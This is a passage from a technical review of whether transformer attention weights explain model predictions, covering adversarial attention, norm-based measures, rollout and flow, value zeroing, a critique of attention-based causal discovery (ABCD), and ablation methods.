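TVD(yₐ, y_b) − λ KL(aₐ ‖ a_b)

where y is the prediction, a the attention weights, and the subscripts stand for the adversary and the ordinary (base) model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and λ controls how strongly training pushes them apart. On all four datasets the adversary reached an average JSD between 0.41 and 0.51, out of a possible 0.69, with no real loss of accuracy. Beyond that, the cost depended on the task. On IMDB, attention that barely overlapped with the original (JSD 0.691) lowered the F1 score only from 0.902 to 0.888, while on diabetes a JSD of 0.646 lowered it from 0.775 to 0.690.

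In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) doubted that this test shows much. An adversary that has to copy another model's outputs, including its mistakes, will tend to use the same patterns in the data and so attend to similar words. The test may therefore understate how freely attention can vary. Without knowing which words were relevant, we also cannot tell whether a heat map that differs greatly from the original is misleading or is another good explanation.

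Jain and Wallace's weak correlations therefore stand, as does their claim that very different attention weights can produce the same predictions. That claim now holds for whole trained models as well, which Wiegreffe and Pinter write should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. However, the adversarial weights found separately for each text exaggerated how much attention can change without affecting the prediction. The IMDB adversary whose attention had almost no overlap with the original model's changed the predicted probabilities by 0.038 on average, nearly four times the change that the earlier search had allowed. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of this debate concerned classifiers built on encoders rather than models that generate text.

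### Adding the length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, approached transformers through the arithmetic of a single head. Its output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector of position j after the head's output matrix. Position j contributes the vector aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), so they measure its contribution by the length of that vector, ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, and a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. A heat map would show the first position as four times as important, although the second contributes five times as much.

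The correction matters most for tokens such as BERT's separator, whose large weights have little effect on the model's predictions. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on a separator and the length of its vector. Short vectors mostly offset the large weights, which fits the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has no information to collect. Common words also had short vectors, but a word's weight was unrelated to how common it was. A heat map of the weights therefore does not show how the model discounts uninformative words by giving them short vectors.

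They also trained a German-to-English translation system and used its attention to match each English word with its German source. The alignment error was 29.8% with raw weights from the best layer and 25.0% with the new measure. Two standard alignment programs scored 28.4% and 21.0%. The improvement appeared when they matched the German word with the English word the system was reading. For the English word it was about to produce, the error in the best layer was still 41.4%. Since the reference is a set of correct translations, lower error makes the measure more plausible but does not prove that it is faithful.

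The measure still ignores direction. If one position contributes (0.4, 0) and another (−0.4, 0), they cancel, yet each receives a score of 0.4. Because the scores are never negative, they are no better than raw weights at showing whether a position supports or opposes the prediction. They also leave out the residual path. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) added that path and the normalisation step after it, and found that other positions accounted for considerably less than half of the result.

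### Rollout and attention flow

Even a perfect account of one layer would not lead back to the input words, because by the later layers every vector is a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention through all the layers. Both first average the heads of each layer into one matrix W, then allow for the residual path by assuming that it carries exactly half of the information:

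A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here I is the identity matrix, in which each position attends only to itself. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first.

Take a text of two words, "not good", and two layers. Each row gives one position's attention to "not" and "good":

| Position | Layer 1, raw | Layer 1, with residual | Layer 2, raw | Layer 2, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
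| "not" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| "good" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |

From the position of "good" at the top, two paths lead to the input word "not". One passes through the position of "not" in the middle, the other through the position of "good". Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results:

0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.36

For the input word "good", the same calculation gives 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.64. The raw weight on "not" in the second layer was only 0.2. That weight omits the information from "not" that the first layer had already mixed into the position of "good", a path that supplies 0.27 of the 0.36 for "not".

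Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from the top to each input word. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, so "not" receives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and "good" receives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Each maximum is calculated separately, so they need not add up to 1. The calculation is slow because its running time grows as the fourth power of the number of tokens.

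Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced each input word with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. However, raw attention in the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, so most of the gain came from correcting for mixed vectors. On a small version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, all three methods barely correlated with gradients, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

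Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes an equal split between attention and the residual path, which later measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues contradict. It also produces the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. That paper still counts rollout's closeness to the model's actual routing of information as an advantage. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout but describes it more narrowly, as a summary of how attention propagates rather than of how the model's internal vectors evolve.

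### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, measure how much position i draws on position j in a given layer by setting j's value vector to zero in every head and recomputing the layer's output at i. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do not change. Deleting the word from the layer's input would also change the weights, and the score would then mix the effect of the missing value vector with the effect of the new weights. Because the comparison uses the output of the whole layer, it also includes the residual path, the normalisation and the feed-forward network.

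They tested the scores on sentences in which one word determines the grammar of a hidden one. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for instance, BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" settles the choice. Raw attention highlighted such words less than random scores did. Mohebbi and colleagues then combined each measure across layers by rollout and compared it with the effect of replacing input words by an "unknown" token. The rank correlations were low throughout:

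| Measure, combined by rollout | BERT as pretrained | BERT trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weight × vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with residual path and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.71 that Abnar and Zuidema found for rollout, since both experiments concerned grammatical agreement and used the same kind of replacement. Training BERT on the task did not help, so the difference probably lies in the models. Success with a small transformer that learned only one task seems to be a poor predictor of success with a large pretrained one. The third row is also a reason for caution, because including more of the layer made the measure worse until value zeroing included the feed-forward network too.

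Value zeroing covers only one layer at a time and still needs rollout, with its simplifications, to trace influence back to the input. Its score is a distance, which has no sign, so it does not distinguish support from opposition. More fundamentally, value zeroing is an ablation. Attention weights help determine its result, but the result cannot be read from an attention matrix alone, so its advantage over the other measures is not an argument for attention heat maps.

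### Training attention to be more faithful

One can also change the model to make its attention weights more informative, rather than correcting the weights afterwards. Tutek and Šnajder traced the problem in LSTMs to training that does nothing to keep each word's information in that word's vector. A classifier is trained only to get the label right, so the vector at "film" may come to represent the verdict on the whole review. When they gave the classifier one word's vector at a time, the average probability on news articles was 0.89, as if almost any word alone justified the label.

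Their most direct remedy, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between a word's vector hₜ after the LSTM and its embedding eₜ before it:

L = (δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

where T is the number of words and δ sets the strength. The average probability from a single word on news articles fell to 0.62. Shuffling the attention weights on IMDB reviews had cost the ordinary model 13.4 points of F1, and it cost the tied model 43.3, while the score with intact weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. An alternative, training the LSTM to fill in masked words as well as classify, cost 26.5 points when they shuffled the weights. Simply attaching the embedding to the LSTM's vector changed little, probably because the model could still rely on the mixed part.

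The greater sensitivity shows that the tied model's output depends on its attention weights. This dependence is necessary for a faithful heat map but not sufficient. Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful distribution as one that favors words a human reader would find relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder describe their methods as a step forward that is "by no means foolproof". In preliminary experiments with deeper LSTMs, the benefit often shrank. With three layers, shuffling lowered the tied IMDB model's score by 21.3 points and the ordinary model's by only 1.4.

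Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, extended the idea to other encoders, including BERT. Their models learn a score s for every word in the vocabulary, regardless of context, and multiply it into the average:

c = Σᵢ hᵢ aᵢ sᵢ

To test the result, they removed words from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped, as Serrano and Smith had done, but deleted them from the input text itself. The figures below are averages over five encoders and five datasets, for the simplest version of the method and the more common of two ways to compute attention in such classifiers:

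| Ranking | Share of words removed before a flip, ordinary model | Same, with word scores | Flips after removing the top word, ordinary model | Same, with word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 44% | 39% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Attention × gradient | 32% | 17% | 11.7% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement was in attention multiplied by its gradient, while raw attention became slightly worse at finding the single most important word. The formula suggests this is because s now accounts for some of a word's importance, and the raw weight leaves out s but the gradient with respect to that weight includes it.

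With the new scores, attention × gradient did better than three other methods in 40 of 50 comparisons, but the other methods were tested on models without the scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that those methods usually needed fewer removals to flip a decision when applied to models with the scores. Part of the gain may therefore come from decisions that are easier to flip, rather than from better explanations.

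### Attention-based measures on recent language models

Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns LSTMs or BERT-like encoders. Most large language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would favor the first tokens of a text in such models without a correction for how many later positions can attend to each token. *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to decoders that handle images and text, and found spurious peaks on the last two image patches instead. Attention flow was too slow to test. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which alters attention and measures the effect.

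Attention has also scored poorly in later comparisons. *Noiser* (2025) scored several methods on six open models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Attention in the last layer averaged −0.04 and rollout averaged −0.03, while three gradient-based methods and an approximation of Shapley values all averaged between 0.48 and 0.59. Rollout's scores ranged from −0.36 on the larger Gemma model to 0.46 on the smaller one, so testing it on one model could easily give the wrong impression. Such scores need some caution, because attribution methods differ in how widely they spread importance over a text, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this alone can affect a test of faithfulness. The same paper describes value zeroing as computationally heavy for these models because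 it requires many passes through the network.

Tracing indirect paths has held up better than using raw attention. A model that reasons in writing draws on its own earlier sentences, so a word in the question can influence the answer through several intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces these paths through the generated text, much as rollout traces them through layers. It compared these graphs with direct attribution on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by deleting the sentences that each ranked highest. The graphs did better in all 40 tests on mathematics problems, by 16% on average, whichever of five methods supplied the direct scores.

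## The case that an attention matrix supports conditional independence tests

For linear-Gaussian variables, a conditional independence test needs only a table of pairwise correlations. Rohekar and colleagues argued in 2023 that the last attention layer of a pretrained transformer supplies such a table. Their method, attention-based causal discovery (ABCD), turns that table into a causal graph over the tokens of one text, with no further training.

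The algebra is valid for the variables it describes. Applying it to the tokens of a text is much harder to defend, and the published experiments mostly don't test that step.

### From an attention matrix to a causal graph

Let X be a column with the values of n variables in a linear-Gaussian SCM, and let U be the column of their noise terms. Entry (i, j) of the matrix G is the direct effect of variable j on variable i, and the diagonal matrix Λ scales the noise. Then

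X = GX + ΛU, so X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU

If the graph has no cycles, (I − G)⁻¹ equals I + G + G² + … + Gⁿ⁻¹. G² adds up the effects along two-step paths, G³ those along three-step paths, and so on. Each entry of the inverse is therefore a total effect, which combines every directed path from one variable to another. If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the covariance of X is

C_X = [(I − G)⁻¹Λ] [(I − G)⁻¹Λ]ᵀ

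An attention head computes Z = AV. Each column of V has one number per token, and multiplying it by A gives the matching column of Z. Rohekar and colleagues treat the columns as repeated observations of the same n tokens, so the covariance of the outputs is A C_V Aᵀ, where C_V is the covariance of the values. If C_V is the identity matrix, this becomes

C_Z = AAᵀ

The two covariances now have the same form. Rohekar and colleagues match A with (I − G)⁻¹Λ and the value vectors with the noise. Under this interpretation, an attention weight is one token's total effect on another, so a large weight does not imply a direct link between them.

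The remaining steps are standard. Dividing entry (i, j) of AAᵀ by the square root of the product of entries (i, i) and (j, j) gives a correlation, and the correlations give a partial correlation for any conditioning set. A constraint-based algorithm, such as PC or FCI, uses these partial correlations to test for conditional independence. Rohekar and colleagues chose ICD, a constraint-based algorithm that, like FCI, allows for unmeasured confounders.

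Their Theorem 1 connects this graph to the text. It assumes that each training sequence came from an SCM, possibly a different one each time, and that training gives each token a unique output vector in the deepest layer. It also assumes the causal Markov and faithfulness conditions. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the true causal graph of a sequence belongs to the equivalence class that a sound algorithm returns when run on AAᵀ from the deepest layer. The proof uses AAᵀ as the covariance of the output vectors. It then takes the graph over the vectors to be the graph over the tokens, because vectors and tokens correspond one to one.

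A corollary covers texts in which an arrow between two words would have no causal meaning. For these texts, the tests are supposed to show only which tokens are conditionally independent. This claim about dependence in the data rests on the same proof.

### The GPT version and a three-token example

ABCD was designed for models like BERT, in which every position can attend to every other. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, adapted it to GPT models, in which a position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The attention matrix is then lower triangular, and so is (I − G)⁻¹ if causes come before their effects. The diagonals still differ, since (I − G)⁻¹ has ones there and an attention matrix usually does not. Let D be the diagonal of A. Dividing each row of A by its diagonal entry gives

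D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹, so G = I − (D⁻¹A)⁻¹

In the original version, equal covariances do not imply that A and (I − G)⁻¹Λ are equal, because many matrices can have the same product with their own transpose. The triangular form closes this gap, since no two lower triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal have the same product with their own transpose.

If a head's attention matrix over three tokens has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). The inverse of that matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −0.5, 1). Subtracting the inverse from I gives G, whose only non-zero entries are the effect of token 1 on token 2, with weight 1, and the effect of token 2 on token 3, with weight 0.5. The graph is therefore the chain 1 → 2 → 3. Token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2 with the same weight,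 0.25, but only token 2 affects it directly.

The conditional independence tests also indicate that tokens 1 and 3 are independent given token 2. The correlations are 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.58 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.41 between tokens 1 and 3. Since 0.71 × 0.58 ≈ 0.41, the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is approximately zero.

For Gaussian variables, −½ ln(1 − r²) converts these correlations to mutual information. Tokens 1 and 3 share 0.09 nats unconditionally and 0 nats given token 2, while tokens 2 and 3 share 0.11 nats given token 1. Rohekar and colleagues use partial correlations only to decide whether to keep an edge. Reading them as estimates of conditional mutual information is therefore an inference from their method, and it holds only for the model's Gaussian variables.

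Without the token order, the tests would not determine the direction of either arrow. The GPT version takes the order as given, adds one token at a time, and tests only the edges between the new token and earlier ones. This is reasonable when a sequence records events in the order they happened, as in a game, but a sentence can mention an effect before its cause, as in "the streets were wet because it had rained".

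### Explaining reviews and film recommendations

In their 2023 experiments, Rohekar and colleagues used the graphs in a second algorithm, CLEANN (causal explanations from attention in neural networks), rather than scoring the graphs themselves. CLEANN looks for a small set of tokens whose removal changes a prediction. It adds the prediction to the sequence as if it were another token, runs the model, and learns a graph from the last layer's attention matrix. CLEANN uses the graph to choose candidate sets of tokens that stay dependent on the prediction when the other tokens on the path to it are known. It removes each set from the input and reruns the model, trying single tokens first and then progressively larger sets, until the prediction changes.

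Rohekar and colleagues object that explanations based on the largest attention weights consider only marginal dependence. A word may receive a large weight from the position that holds the prediction and still be irrelevant to it once another word is known. In one negative review, their method, CLEANN, chose "bad" and "but", whereas two methods based directly on attention chose "bad" together with "pizza" or "cinema". CLEANN's choice is a more plausible explanation, but it does not necessarily reflect the model's computation more faithfully.

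For a larger comparison, they fine-tuned BERT to classify IMDB reviews and measured the mean number of tokens in an explaining set, over 25,000 reviews of each length:

| Method | 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by attention weight | 5.52 | 8.88 | 12.71 | 13.14 |
| The same, keeping only tokens that narrow the gap to the runner-up | 3.62 | 4.63 | 6.03 | 6.41 |
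| CLEANN | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.53 |

CLEANN's sets were the smallest at every length and hardly grew at lengths beyond 30 tokens. This is evidence about influence in the model, because CLEANN accepts a set only after the model has changed its prediction. It is much weaker evidence that the graphs are right. CLEANN tries its candidates in order of size, while the two baselines build up one set by hill climbing, so CLEANN could find smaller sets even with a poor graph. Running the same search on random graphs would have helped show whether the smaller sets came from the graphs or the search method, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

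Rohekar and colleagues also treat the significance level of the CI tests as a search setting. If CLEANN finds no explanation, they recommend raising the level, which keeps more edges and so provides more candidates. Fine-tuning raises another difficulty, because Theorem 1 requires output vectors that identify their tokens. Pretraining BERT to fill in masked words encourages this, but training it to classify reviews does not.

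The second task used BERT4Rec, a transformer that recommends films from a user's history, trained on the MovieLens 1M dataset. CLEANN found a smaller explaining set than the plain attention search in about 25% of sessions and a larger one in about 10%. Removing CLEANN's set also tended to promote a film that had ranked higher in the original top five. Rohekar and colleagues count this as a success, since removing the films that explain the first recommendation should have little effect on the others. Hidden confounders are realistic here because a user's intentions can influence several choices. But nobody knows the true graph of those choices, so the experiment could not check whether CLEANN recovered it.

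### Othello and chess

Board games offer a better test, because the rules determine which earlier moves made a later one possible. In the 2025 paper, Rohekar and colleagues studied two GPT models that other researchers had trained on move sequences alone, without the board or the rules. The Othello model had seen about 132,000 real games and the chess model about 2.9 million. The test games were sequences of random legal moves, so that a model could not do well just by imitating good play. The Othello model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves.

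Rohekar and colleagues did not score whether the recovered graphs were correct. They defined a confidence score from the p-values of the CI tests:

R(A) = H_ind − H_dep

H_ind is the entropy of the p-values at or above the significance level, where the test accepts independence, and H_dep is the entropy of those below it. If two variables are independent, a valid test produces p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have high entropy. Strong dependences produce p-values close to 0, which have low entropy. A high score is therefore supposed to mean that an attention matrix separates dependent from independent pairs clearly, though not necessarily correctly.

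In both games, the models were more likely to make a legal move when the score was high. For Othello, Rohekar and colleagues also compared the average score before legal and illegal moves at six sequence lengths from 15 to 30 moves, using different sets of tests to compute the score. The difference was statistically significant only at 20 moves with pairwise tests alone, and only at 17 with tests that conditioned on exactly one other move. With all the tests needed to build the graph, it was significant from 15 to 22 moves and positive at every length.

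This comparison is the best evidence that the conditional tests add something to the pairwise ones, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the graphs. However, some of the improvement may arise simply because the full set contains many more p-values, which should make the estimate of their entropy less noisy.

They also removed heads from the network's last layer, which has eight heads. Removing the heads with the lowest confidence scores impaired legal play less than removing those with the highest, so the score is related to a head's influence in the model. But the experiment did not control for simpler properties that might predict the same result, such as whether a head attends mostly to a single uninformative token.

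The paper compares a recovered graph with the rules only in individual illustrated games. In a four-move Othello opening, move 1 does not depend on move 0, move 2 depends on move 0 because move 0 turned a disc black, and move 3 depends on moves 0 and 1. The graph has exactly these relations. In the chess example, one edge represents White's first move prompting a reply from Black, which is a guess about motives rather than a consequence of the rules.

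One correct graph over four moves is encouraging, but it could easily be a favourable example. A short program could list the earlier moves that made each Othello move legal and score thousands of recovered graphs against that list. Neither paper reports such a score. According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, where GPT generates illegal moves "it also fails to capture a causal structure", but the experiments show only lower confidence on average.

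### Problems with the derivation

Rohekar and colleagues traced ABCD's errors to a transformer's wrong predictions and the wrong conditional independence tests that result. They expected larger models and more data to reduce both. Several problems would remain even with a perfect model.

The most serious problem is the claim that the value vectors have identity covariance. Both papers derive it from the central limit theorem, but the theorem implies only that a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, and two such sums can still be correlated. The values are V = YW, where the rows of Y are the tokens' vectors as they enter the layer. Even if the entries of W were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the covariance of the values would be σ²YYᵀ, which is a multiple of the identity only if the tokens' vectors are mutually orthogonal and equally long.

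Suppose that "waste" and "awful" enter the last layer with equally long vectors whose cosine similarity is 0.8, and that each attends only to itself. A is then the identity matrix, so AAᵀ gives a correlation of zero between the two words. But with random W as above, the correlation between their outputs is 0.8. In a deep network, the vectors entering the last layer are mixtures of several tokens, so they are unlikely to be orthogonal. AAᵀ also ignores the lengths of the value vectors, so it counts a large weight on BERT's separator in full even though the separator's value vector is short. Measuring C_V and using A C_V Aᵀ would fix this step, but the test would then need more than the attention matrix.

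Even a correct covariance would still describe how the components of the vectors vary within one text, while dependence in the data is about how tokens vary from one text to another. Theorem 1 is meant to connect the two through output vectors that identify their tokens, but identification is not enough. Let two tokens be independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. The first output is the first coin, and the second output is the second coin plus a tenth of the first. The second output is 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1, so it always reveals the second coin. Yet the outputs have a correlation of about 0.1, although the coins are independent. The proof would require each output to depend on its own token alone, but attention makes it depend on other tokens as well.

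The match with an SCM also proves less than it seems to, because any lower triangular attention matrix with a positive diagonal corresponds to some G, whatever the network has learned. In the extreme case, a head spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens. For three tokens, its rows are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Dividing each row by its diagonal entry turns every non-zero entry into 1, and G is again the chain 1 → 2 → 3, now with both weights equal to 1. A longer text gives a longer chain. Such a head does not distinguish between tokens, but the method still returns a graph in which each token causes the next. Running the method on an untrained network would show how much structure comes from the triangular shape alone, but neither paper did this.

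In the GPT version, Rohekar and colleagues handle hidden confounders by deleting their rows and columns from (I − G)⁻¹. This discards the confounders' contribution to the covariance, which the CI tests need. Suppose that a hidden variable affects tokens 1 and 2, which do not affect each other. Deleting it leaves the identity matrix, so the method would calculate a correlation of zero, even though the hidden variable makes the two tokens correlated.

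### Thresholds, heads and the residual path

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, except where the model blocks attention to later tokens. Every entry of AAᵀ is therefore positive, so every pair of tokens is positively correlated. Partial correlations can be zero, as in the three-token example, but only by numerical coincidence. In that example, weights of 0.26 on token 1 and 0.24 on token 2 would have made the partial correlation nonzero. Whether a test finds independence therefore depends on the threshold below which a partial correlation counts as zero.

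The GPT version uses Fisher's test, with a significance level of 0.01:

z = √(n − k − 3) · artanh(r)

Here n is the sample size, k is the number of variables conditioned on, and the test accepts independence if z lies between −2.58 and 2.58. Neither paper states n. If each column of V is an observation, n would be 64 for one BERT head and 768 for its 12 heads together. Ordinary CI tests also assume that observations are independent, but the columns of a trained value matrix may not be.

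The choice of n changes the graph once the example includes the residual path, which ABCD leaves out. If attention and the residual path get equal weight, as attention rollout assumes, the example's attention matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.125, 0.125, 0.75). The partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 then rises from 0 to about 0.10. With n = 64, z is about 0.8 and the test deletes the edge between tokens 1 and 3. With n = 768, z is about 2.9 and the edge stays.

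When a layer has several heads, it is unclear which graph is the right one. For BERT, Rohekar and colleagues describe the heads as a mixture of graphs, although CLEANN's algorithm takes a single matrix from the last layer. For GPT, they learn one graph per head and average the confidence scores. However, the layer's output sums the heads' contributions, and independences that hold within each head need not hold in the sum. If the original example had a second head in which each token attends only to itself, and the two heads' values were uncorrelated, tokens 1 and 3 would be independent given token 2 within each head, but their partial correlation in the sum would be 0.11.

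The GPT version divides by the diagonal entry, so a tiny entry inflates the edge weights. If token 3 gives itself a weight of 0.01 and each of the other tokens 0.495, the edge from token 2 to token 3 has a weight of 49.5 instead of 0.5. The division doesn't affect the CI tests, because rescaling a row of A cancels out of the correlations. Plain AAᵀ, without D, would therefore have given the same p-values and confidence scores. The small entry still causes a problem, because it makes token 3 an almost perfect copy of token 2. Given token 3, the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 2 is only 0.014, so a search that ignores token order would probably delete a real edge. The GPT version avoids this error because it finishes testing the edge between tokens 1 and 2 before it adds token 3.

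### Replies and related work

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of ABCD and no detailed reply to its derivation. *C2DLM* (2025), a paper on diffusion language models, comes closest to a published objection. It accepts that attention and causal graphs are linked through their covariance, but warns that attention sinks, tokens that attract very large weights, produce outliers that make attention harder to interpret. In the GPT version, a sink would become a cause of every token after it. For example, if tokens 2 and 3 each give 0.9 of their attention to token 1 and the rest to themselves, G contains an edge of weight 9 from token 1 to each of them.

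ABCD interprets attention weights as total effects, but other work on small transformers interprets them as direct links. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), models with two attention layers were trained on sequences with known graphs, and their average attention pattern came close to the adjacency matrix, the table of direct links. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) also uses attention scores to estimate that matrix. In the three-token example, treating attention as an adjacency matrix would add an edge from token 1 to token 3, which ABCD rules out. The settings differ too much for either result to refute the other, but training evidently does not always turn attention into a table of total effects.

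Using the deepest layer and treating heads separately also looks questionable. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) found that attention scores revealed much more of the learned structure in one-layer transformers than in deep ones, which it attributes to the mixing of tokens across layers. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) examined TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, and found that the causal structure among input features was spread across heads and not visible in any single one. Neither paper ran ABCD's partial correlations, so this evidence is indirect.

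CI tests can also use a pretrained transformer's predictions instead of its attention weights. *SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) estimates CMI by sampling many possible histories from a model and comparing its predictions with and without a given event. The estimate uses variation across sequences, which is needed to measure dependence in the data, and it needs no Gaussian assumption. Its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts, and a causal reading still requires that there are no unmeasured confounders. On synthetic sequences with known graphs, the method reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with about 0.50 for an attention baseline, but Math did not compare it with ABCD.

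## Do attention weights predict what happens when an input is removed?

Critics and defenders of attention as explanation agree that influence in the model can be tested by removing something and measuring how the output changes. Attention weights averaged over heads do not reliably predict that change. Since 2025, however, researchers have shown that a sum of the heads' attention weights, with one learned coefficient per head, predicts the change about as well as methods that take far longer to run.

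Attention weights contain information about influence, but the heads with the most informative weights don't necessarily produce the model's behaviour. In one set of small models, some attention patterns that predict a behaviour turned out to suppress it.

### Four interventions and what each can test

An ablation removes or neutralises part of a model's input or computation. The debate about attention involves four kinds of ablation, and people often cite a result from one as if it came from another. The head from the earlier example attends to "waste", "awful" and "film" with weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The value vectors are (−2, 1) for the first two words and (0, 1) for "film", so the head's output without ablation is (−1.6, 1).

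| Intervention | Output of the head | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "waste" from the text | Depends on what earlier layers had copied from "waste" to other positions | The prediction depends on the word, by whatever route |
| Cut the head's link to "waste" | (−0.67, 1) | The prediction depends on what this head takes directly from that position |
| Replace the weights with a constant pattern, here ⅓ each | (−1.33, 1) | The prediction depends on how the head adapts its attention to the text |
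| Zero the head | (0, 0) | The prediction depends on the head as a whole |

In attention knockout, researchers cut a link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The link's weight becomes zero and the other weights in the row grow so that they still sum to one, as in Serrano and Smith's erasure tests. Cutting every link to a word, in all layers and heads, is close to deleting the word, except that the other words keep their places in the sequence. Cutting the link in one head is a much narrower test, because the model may still get the same information from another head or a neighbouring position.

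A heat map that highlights "waste" is usually meant as a claim about that word, so the right test is deletion or a complete knockout. Zeroing a head cannot test the claim because it removes the head's input from every position, and replacing its attention weights with a constant pattern cannot because information from "waste" still passes through the head.

### Why a large weight can go with a small effect

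For a single head, we can calculate exactly what a knockout does. Let a be the weight on one position, v the value vector there, and z the head's output. The other positions together contribute z − av, and the softmax scales this up by 1/(1 − a), so the output changes by

a / (1 − a) · (z − v)

The attention weight determines the first factor but not the second. For "waste", the first factor is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3, but z − v is only (0.4, 0), because "awful" has the same value vector and the output was already close to v. If all three words had the same value vector, cutting the link would not change the output, however large the weight.

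Attention sinks are the best-known case of tokens that receive large attention weights but contribute little content. BERT's separator token is one, and in other models the first token often is too. Each row of weights must sum to 1, so a head has to distribute its weight even when no position holds relevant information. Weight on a position with a short value vector adds the least to the head's output.

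But a sink can still matter. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink with the value vector (0, 0) and 0.1 to "waste", and its output is (−0.2, 0.1). Setting the sink's value vector to zero changes nothing, since it was already zero. Cutting the link to the sink moves all the attention to "waste" and changes the output to (−2, 1), which is ten times as long. The sink adds no content, but its weight determines how strongly "waste" contributes to the output. Whether the weight of 0.9 was misleading therefore depends on the intervention, and a knockout that includes sinks may show a large effect unrelated to what the sinks contain.

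Attention weights are never negative, so a large one may also belong to a head that lowers the probability of the word it attends to. Removing the attention then makes the word more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found signs that heads often counteract a behaviour. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They seem to account for much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Zeroing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Those heads might suppress it, but the measure compares predictions late in a text with predictions early in it, so removing a head that mainly helped the early predictions would also raise the score.

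### Learning how much to rely on each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, began by observing that heads differ in how useful their weights are. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the model's answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. A plain average of the weights across heads counts all of these heads equally.

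Their method, AT2, gives each part of the input, or source, the score

score(s) = Σ θₕ aₕ(s)

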